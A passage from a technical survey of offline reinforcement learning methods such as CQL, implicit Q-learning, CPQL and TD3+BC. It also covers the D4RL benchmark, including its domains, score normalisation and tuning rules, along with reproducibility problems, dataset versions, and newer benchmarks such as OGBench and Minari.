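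Implicit Q-learning trains its Q-function without using any unrecorded actions, so it doesn't need to push their values down as CQL does. But a valuable action that is rare in the data may barely raise V. If one recorded action in a hundred is worth 10 and the rest are worth 0, τ = 0.9 gives a V of only 0.83. On the two large-maze datasets, implicit Q-learning scores 39.6 and 47.5, roughly three times CQL's results, but on one of the simplest mazes it scores 62.2 against CQL's 84.

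Low estimates cause a different problem when an agent continues to learn online after offline training. If CQL rates a good action far below its true value, a mediocre action that the agent tries may return more than the Q-function's estimate for the good one. The agent then switches to the worse action and loses some of what it learned offline. *Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Inverse Optimization* (2024) describes this unlearning and adopts the remedy from *Cal-QL* (2023), another method from Levine's group. Cal-QL switches off the push-down term wherever the policy's estimated value has fallen to that of a reference policy, such as the behaviour policy.

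In the two-action example, the behaviour policy's true value is 4.8, so Cal-QL would stop pushing the learned policy's estimate down at 4.8 instead of continuing to 3.55. That estimate is still higher than the learned policy's true value of 4.2. Cal-QL thus gives up the lower bound for policies worse than the reference policy to keep its values on a realistic scale.

*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) keeps CQL's penalty but changes the Bellman target. Its method, Conservative Peng's Q(λ) (CPQL), uses rewards from up to five consecutive recorded steps, so the target relies less on the network's own estimates. A parameter λ controls how much weight the recorded behaviour gets. In exact form, the resulting values are those of a policy that follows the behaviour policy with probability λ and the learned policy otherwise.

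In the looping-state example, a 2-point overestimate of action b raised the value of a from 10 to 28. With λ = 0.5, it would rise only to 19 even without a penalty, so a smaller α can correct the remaining overestimate. In Kim and Oh's tests on Walker2d, CPQL was much less sensitive to α than CQL.

| Total score | CQL | Implicit Q-learning | CPQL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AntMaze (6 datasets) | 303.6 | 378.0 | 397.6 |
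| Adroit (8 datasets) | 93.6 | 118.1 | 166.7 |

CPQL also avoided, or quickly recovered from, the usual drop in performance at the start of online learning, and then improved faster than Cal-QL. Its guarantee of doing at least as well as the behaviour policy applies to the mixture of the learned and behaviour policies, but the algorithm trains the learned policy as a separate network. Kim and Oh warn that multi-step targets can hurt performance on low-quality data, where the recorded rewards reflect poor decisions. Setting λ to 0 restores the single-step target.

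## D4RL: a shared test for offline methods, and what its scores show

CQL's results in mazes and with a simulated robot hand come from D4RL (Datasets for Deep Data-Driven Reinforcement Learning), a benchmark that Levine's group released in 2020. Before D4RL, researchers mostly made datasets by recording an ordinary agent as it trained on tasks designed for online learning, as in the BEAR experiments. In *D4RL*, Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) object that such data are unlike most real records. A partly trained agent is already trying to solve the task being tested, whereas real logs often come from people, hand-written controllers or agents with other goals.

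The earlier tests also did little to distinguish good methods from simple ones, as Wu and colleagues had found when simplified versions of BEAR outscored the original. Researchers also had no agreed procedure for running the tests.

Real datasets would make a more convincing test, but policies learned from them are hard to evaluate. A learned policy takes actions that the log lacks, so researchers must either run it in the real system or estimate its return from the log. Those estimates can be very noisy. In a 2017 advertising contest, for example, the top entries were statistically indistinguishable from the baseline even though the dataset was unusually large. D4RL therefore pairs each fixed dataset, typically of a million steps, with a simulator for testing the finished policy.

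### Seven domains

The benchmark has 42 datasets in seven domains.

| Domain | Task | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Maze2D | Move a ball to a goal in a maze | A planner that heads for random goals |
| AntMaze | Walk a four-legged robot to a goal in a maze | The same planner, guiding a trained walking policy |
| Gym-MuJoCo | Make Hopper, HalfCheetah or Walker2d run | Random, partly trained and expert policies, and mixtures of them |
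| Adroit | Use a robot hand to twirl a pen, open a door, hammer a nail or move a ball | 25 human demonstrations per task, a trained expert, and a policy that imitates the humans |
| Franka Kitchen | Use a robot arm to rearrange a kitchen | Human demonstrations |
| Flow | Control cars so that traffic keeps moving | A standard model of human driving, or random acceleration |
| CARLA | Drive a car using camera images | Hand-written controllers |

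Fu and colleagues chose the D4RL datasets to cover several difficulties. Some are narrow, such as those from a single expert. Others are undirected, because whoever produced them was pursuing different goals, but an agent can still learn from them by stitching together parts of separate trajectories.

Several tasks have sparse rewards, so the agent gets no reward until it succeeds. In online learning, this is hard partly because the agent must first find the goal by chance. A fixed dataset removes that difficulty and isolates the problem of working out which earlier actions led to the reward.

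Human demonstrators and hand-written controllers can also be hard to model, because their actions may depend on more than the current state. The maze planner, for example, stores the last waypoint it reached, so it may act differently in the same state. A method such as BEAR, which models the behaviour policy from the current state alone, can only approximate such behaviour.

### AntMaze and Franka Kitchen

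In AntMaze, the agent controls the eight joints of the simulated Ant and receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The three mazes are a simple U shape, a medium maze and a large maze. To produce the data, Fu and colleagues trained a policy to walk to nearby points and used the planner to supply those points one after another.

In the simplest dataset, the robot always walks from a fixed start to a specific goal. In the "diverse" datasets, both start and goal are random. In the "play" datasets, the researchers picked the starts and goals by hand, and the goals may differ from the one used in the final test. The agent must therefore learn both how to walk and which way to go. To check that the large maze was solvable, Fu and colleagues plotted the trajectories and confirmed that the robot had passed through each corridor several times.

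Franka Kitchen is a stitching test without a maze. A robot arm must complete four subtasks, such as opening the microwave and a sliding cabinet, moving the kettle to the top burner and switching on the light. Three datasets pose the problem at different levels of difficulty:

- **Complete** has only 3,680 steps, but every demonstration performs all four subtasks in order, which suits behavioural cloning.
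- **Partial** has 136,950 steps of people performing various subtasks, many of them irrelevant. Some of the demonstrations solve the whole task, so an agent could succeed by imitating the right ones.
- **Mixed** is the same size, but no demonstration solves the whole task. The agent has to assemble the solution from pieces, and must cope with states between those pieces that nobody recorded.

### The score and the tuning rule

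Returns differ greatly in size from task to task, so D4RL converts them to a common scale:

normalised score = 100 × (score − random score) / (expert score − random score)

On the mixed kitchen data, behavioural cloning completed 1.9 of the 4 subtasks on average. A random policy completes none, and the reference score is 4, the maximum, so the normalised score is 100 × 1.9 / 4 = 47.5.

A score of 100 means different things in different domains. In AntMaze and Franka Kitchen it is the best possible score, in Gym-MuJoCo it is the return of an agent trained online with SAC, and in Flow it is the return of a hand-written controller. Scores can therefore exceed 100, and one method reached 196.4 on a Flow dataset. Scores can also be negative, which means worse than random. An average over several domains combines scores measured against different references.

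Fu and colleagues also separate D4RL's tuning tasks from its evaluation tasks, because earlier studies, including that of Wu and colleagues, had tuned their methods in the simulator. Researchers may tune on the pen and door tasks, for example, but must then run the hammer and ball tasks with the same settings. Likewise, they may tune on HalfCheetah and Walker2d but not on Hopper or Ant. The published list of these tasks covers four of the seven domains, omitting Franka Kitchen, Flow and CARLA.

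### What defeated the methods of 2020

Fu and colleagues ran behavioural cloning, SAC and offline methods including BEAR, BCQ and CQL, mostly with default settings and three training runs each. The offline methods did best on data from trained agents, the kind of data researchers had used to develop them. They often matched the expert policies that had generated the data and outperformed weaker ones. Online SAC never reached the goal in any AntMaze task, but several offline methods often reached it in the simplest maze.

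Undirected data was much harder for the methods to learn from. No method scored above 41 in the large maze, even with only a simple ball to steer. In the large AntMaze, BCQ scored just 6.7 and 2.2 on the two datasets, and only CQL did better. The CQL paper had left BCQ out of its comparison.

Mixed data were also difficult. The "medium-expert" datasets combine equal amounts of expert and mediocre behaviour, yet most methods gained little from the expert half. On HalfCheetah, behavioural cloning scored 36.1 on the medium data and 35.8 on medium-expert. Small sets of human demonstrations were also hard to learn from, and no method scored above 2 in CARLA's town.

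A method could do well compared with others and still fail at what the dataset was meant to test. On the mixed kitchen data, CQL had the highest score, 51.0, but this is about two subtasks out of four. Behavioural cloning, which cannot deliberately combine demonstrations, was only 3.5 points behind, or about a seventh of a subtask. It is hard to tell from these scores whether CQL had learned to stitch.

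### A one-line rival

The locomotion tasks soon raised a different doubt. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, asked how little one had to add to an online algorithm to make it work offline. Fujimoto had earlier led the work on BCQ. Their method, TD3+BC, keeps the Q-function update of TD3 unchanged and adds one imitation term to the actor's objective, which becomes

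average of [λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²]

Here π(s) is the actor's choice and a is the recorded action. The first part favours high Q-values, and the second penalises actions that differ from the recorded ones. Q-values depend on the size of the rewards, so Fujimoto and Gu set λ to 2.5 divided by the average absolute Q-value. If all rewards double, λ halves and the balance stays the same. The only other change is to rescale the state measurements so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

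Fujimoto and Gu tested TD3+BC on 15 datasets, covering three robots and five kinds of data, and re-ran CQL with its original code. TD3+BC scored 979.3 in total and CQL 764.3. On the same hardware, TD3+BC took 39 minutes to train and CQL took 4 hours 11 minutes, partly because CQL evaluates many sampled actions at each update.

CQL's re-run scores were well below those in its own paper, as the table shows. The last row gives the total score across all 15 datasets, including those not listed.

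| Dataset | CQL, original paper | CQL, re-run | TD3+BC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 62.4 | 27.1 | 97.9 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 98.7 | 68.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 111.0 | 111.4 | 112.2 |
| Hopper medium | 58.0 | 44.2 | 99.5 |
| Total of 15 | 997.0 | 764.3 | 979.3 |

With the original figures, CQL's total is slightly higher than TD3+BC's. But it includes a surprisingly high 153.9 on Walker2d's expert data, where the re-run gave 103.8. Without this dataset, TD3+BC's total is 30 points above CQL's in the original figures and 213 above it in the re-run. TD3+BC, a much simpler method, therefore roughly matches CQL on these tasks with either set of figures, but is far better only with those from the re-run.

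Fujimoto and Gu also examined CQL's changes to SAC besides the conservative penalty. These include larger networks, a slower actor, an initial phase of pure imitation, and a final policy that samples ten actions and takes the best. Removing such changes caused large drops on many datasets, so the penalty alone does not account for CQL's scores. Fujimoto and Gu consider the changes poorly justified, although the slower actor has a basis in CQL's theory. They also suspect that the changes were chosen with the test datasets in mind, since the paper mentions no separate tuning tasks. They broke D4RL's tuning rule themselves by choosing the value 2.5 using Hopper, which the rule reserves for evaluation, though they then kept that value for every dataset.

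Fujimoto and Gu found another problem that average scores do not show. For each trained policy, they compared the worst of ten test episodes with the average. The worst episode was usually close to the average with online TD3, but it could be far worse with every offline method they tested, including their own, TD3+BC. Performance also varied between evaluations near the end of training, so the score could depend on when training stopped. Random action choices cannot be the cause in TD3+BC, because its policy always takes the same action in a given state. They suspect that the policies generalise poorly to states the data do not cover. For a medical or driving system, an occasional very bad episode could matter more than a high average.

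TD3+BC did well mainly on locomotion tasks. On the two large AntMaze datasets, it scored 0.0 and 0.2, compared with about 15 for CQL. On a half-random, half-expert mixture of Walker2d data, it scored 28.8 and CQL scored 100.3. Staying close to the recorded actions works well when the data contain long stretches of good behaviour, but much less well when the agent must pick out or recombine the good parts.

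### Versions and copied numbers

D4RL's datasets come in several versions, and scores on one version are not comparable with scores on another. Fujimoto and Gu used version 0 for their main results, then ran TD3+BC on version 2 with the same settings. On Hopper's medium data, its score fell from 99.5 to 59.3. On Walker2d's medium-replay data, which record everything an agent experienced until it reached medium level, the score rose from 25.2 to 81.8. These changes are larger than many of the gaps between competing methods.

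On CQL's project page, *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline RL*, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues announce that they have updated the method's results for version 2, and they link to code and training logs. The notice is dated 29 November, with no year. They do not mention Fujimoto and Gu in it, so they address the failed reproduction only indirectly, by giving others code and logs to check.

Later comparisons suggest that the gap mostly disappears on version 2. In *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Chae, Park and colleagues (2026) list scores for nine locomotion datasets, on which CQL averages 77.6 and TD3+BC averages 75.3. CQL scores 91.6 on HalfCheetah medium-expert, more than three times its score in the version 0 re-run. But the paper's AntMaze table repeats old version 0 scores for both methods beside new results on version 2, which shows how easily comparisons can mix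 versions.

Copying mistakes add to the confusion. The CQL paper prints identical scores for five rival methods on two different Walker2d datasets, medium-expert and mixed. On medium-expert, it lists 10.8 for BEAR and 0.9 for one version of BRAC, while D4RL's table lists 40.1 and 81.6. CQL's apparent ninefold lead over its rivals on that dataset is therefore unreliable. D4RL's table also swaps the medium-expert scores that the CQL paper reports for CQL on Hopper and Walker2d.

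### Tuning that papers leave out

Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* that many published results are not strictly offline, because researchers often train policies with many settings, run them in the simulator and report the best. The number of trials varies and often goes unreported, so a higher score may reflect more tuning instead of a better method. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt (2025) also note in *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that some recent methods, including ReBRAC, a descendant of TD3+BC, use settings tuned for each dataset, while older methods such as CQL use the same settings across similar tasks.

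Researchers have also tested methods on a narrow range of tasks. Jackson and colleagues list the tasks used to test ten methods in their original papers. Five of the methods were tested only on locomotion or Adroit tasks, and none were tested on Flow or CARLA, although D4RL was meant to move research beyond data from trained agents.

To fix this, they make tuning part of the test. For each method, they train 20 policies with settings drawn at random from the range in its original paper, and record each policy's returns over many episodes. They then simulate a practitioner who has eight of these policies and can run only a limited number of trials. A *bandit algorithm* selects the policy to try next, favouring those that have done well or that it has rarely tried. After each trial, the researchers note the true average return of the policy that currently looks best. Repeating this 500 times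 gives a curve of expected performance against the number of trials.

On nine datasets from five domains, no method was consistently best. ReBRAC scored highest for at least one number of trials on five datasets, and implicit Q-learning did so on four. Outside locomotion, where their authors had never tested them, three methods that learn a simulator of the environment ranked sixth or lower out of ten and failed to beat behavioural cloning.

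More trials did not always help. On Hopper's medium data, some ReBRAC policies had a lower average return than others but a higher return in their best episode. One lucky episode could make such a policy look like the best choice, so the expected result sometimes fell after the first few trials. This follows from the variation between episodes that Fujimoto and Gu had described.

The protocol shows how much tuning a method needs, but its results still depend on the implementation and on the range of settings each method's authors published. Jackson and colleagues exclude CQL from a framework that combines parts of earlier methods because "its substandard performance does not justify its complexity". In their version, CQL scored below 4 on the expert data for all three locomotion robots, while in Fujimoto and Gu's re-run it scored between 82 and 111. Scores that low are more likely to come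 from the settings, the code or the dataset version than from the idea of conservative values, so they are weak evidence for abandoning CQL.

### D4RL in 2026

D4RL is still the standard benchmark for offline control, according to *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), but it no longer separates the best methods as well as it did. *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026) describes D4RL's standard tasks as saturated since 2024. That description fits AntMaze, where the method of Chae and colleagues averages 90.5, and nearly fits locomotion, where several methods average between 85 and 91. Adroit is not saturated. On its human and cloned datasets, no method in Chae and colleagues' comparison averages more than 28, and none scores above 1 on moving the ball.

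Many researchers now use OGBench, a newer benchmark from Levine's group, alongside D4RL or instead of it. *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* (2026), for example, reports results on both. OGBench includes mazes for a humanoid robot, a football task for the Ant, and puzzles for a robot arm. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) lists the abilities OGBench is meant to test, including planning over long periods, stitching, reaching unfamiliar goals and coping with chance events. Fu and colleagues had named chance events as a gap in D4RL.

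OGBench's designers built it for agents that must reach whatever goal they are given, but it also has versions with ordinary rewards. On 50 of these, Chae and colleagues' new method averages 60.3, compared with 2.8 for behavioural cloning. Their method still has much room for improvement in the large humanoid maze, where it succeeds only 8.3 per cent of the time.

D4RL's datasets also depend on simulator versions that nobody maintains any more, and the files do not record all the settings needed to recreate the data. In *Minari*, Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) present a library that stores these settings with each dataset. It includes new versions of D4RL's maze, hand and kitchen data for current software, while its locomotion data are new and come from stronger experts. On Walker2d, the new expert gets 1.49 times as much reward as D4RL's, so a policy that scores 100 on D4RL's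 scale would score about 67 on Minari's.

Results on the regenerated mazes also differ. Behavioural cloning, which scored 0 on both of D4RL's large AntMaze datasets, scores 20 and 16 on the new ones. Across all six AntMaze datasets, it averages 47.0 and CQL averages 31.9. Younis and colleagues attribute the higher cloning scores to changes in the maze software and the planner's routes. They did not tune any method for the new data, and they report the best point in each training run, which inflates every method's score. Even so, if cloning alone can sometimes cross the large maze, success there is weaker evidence of stitching than it was in 2020.
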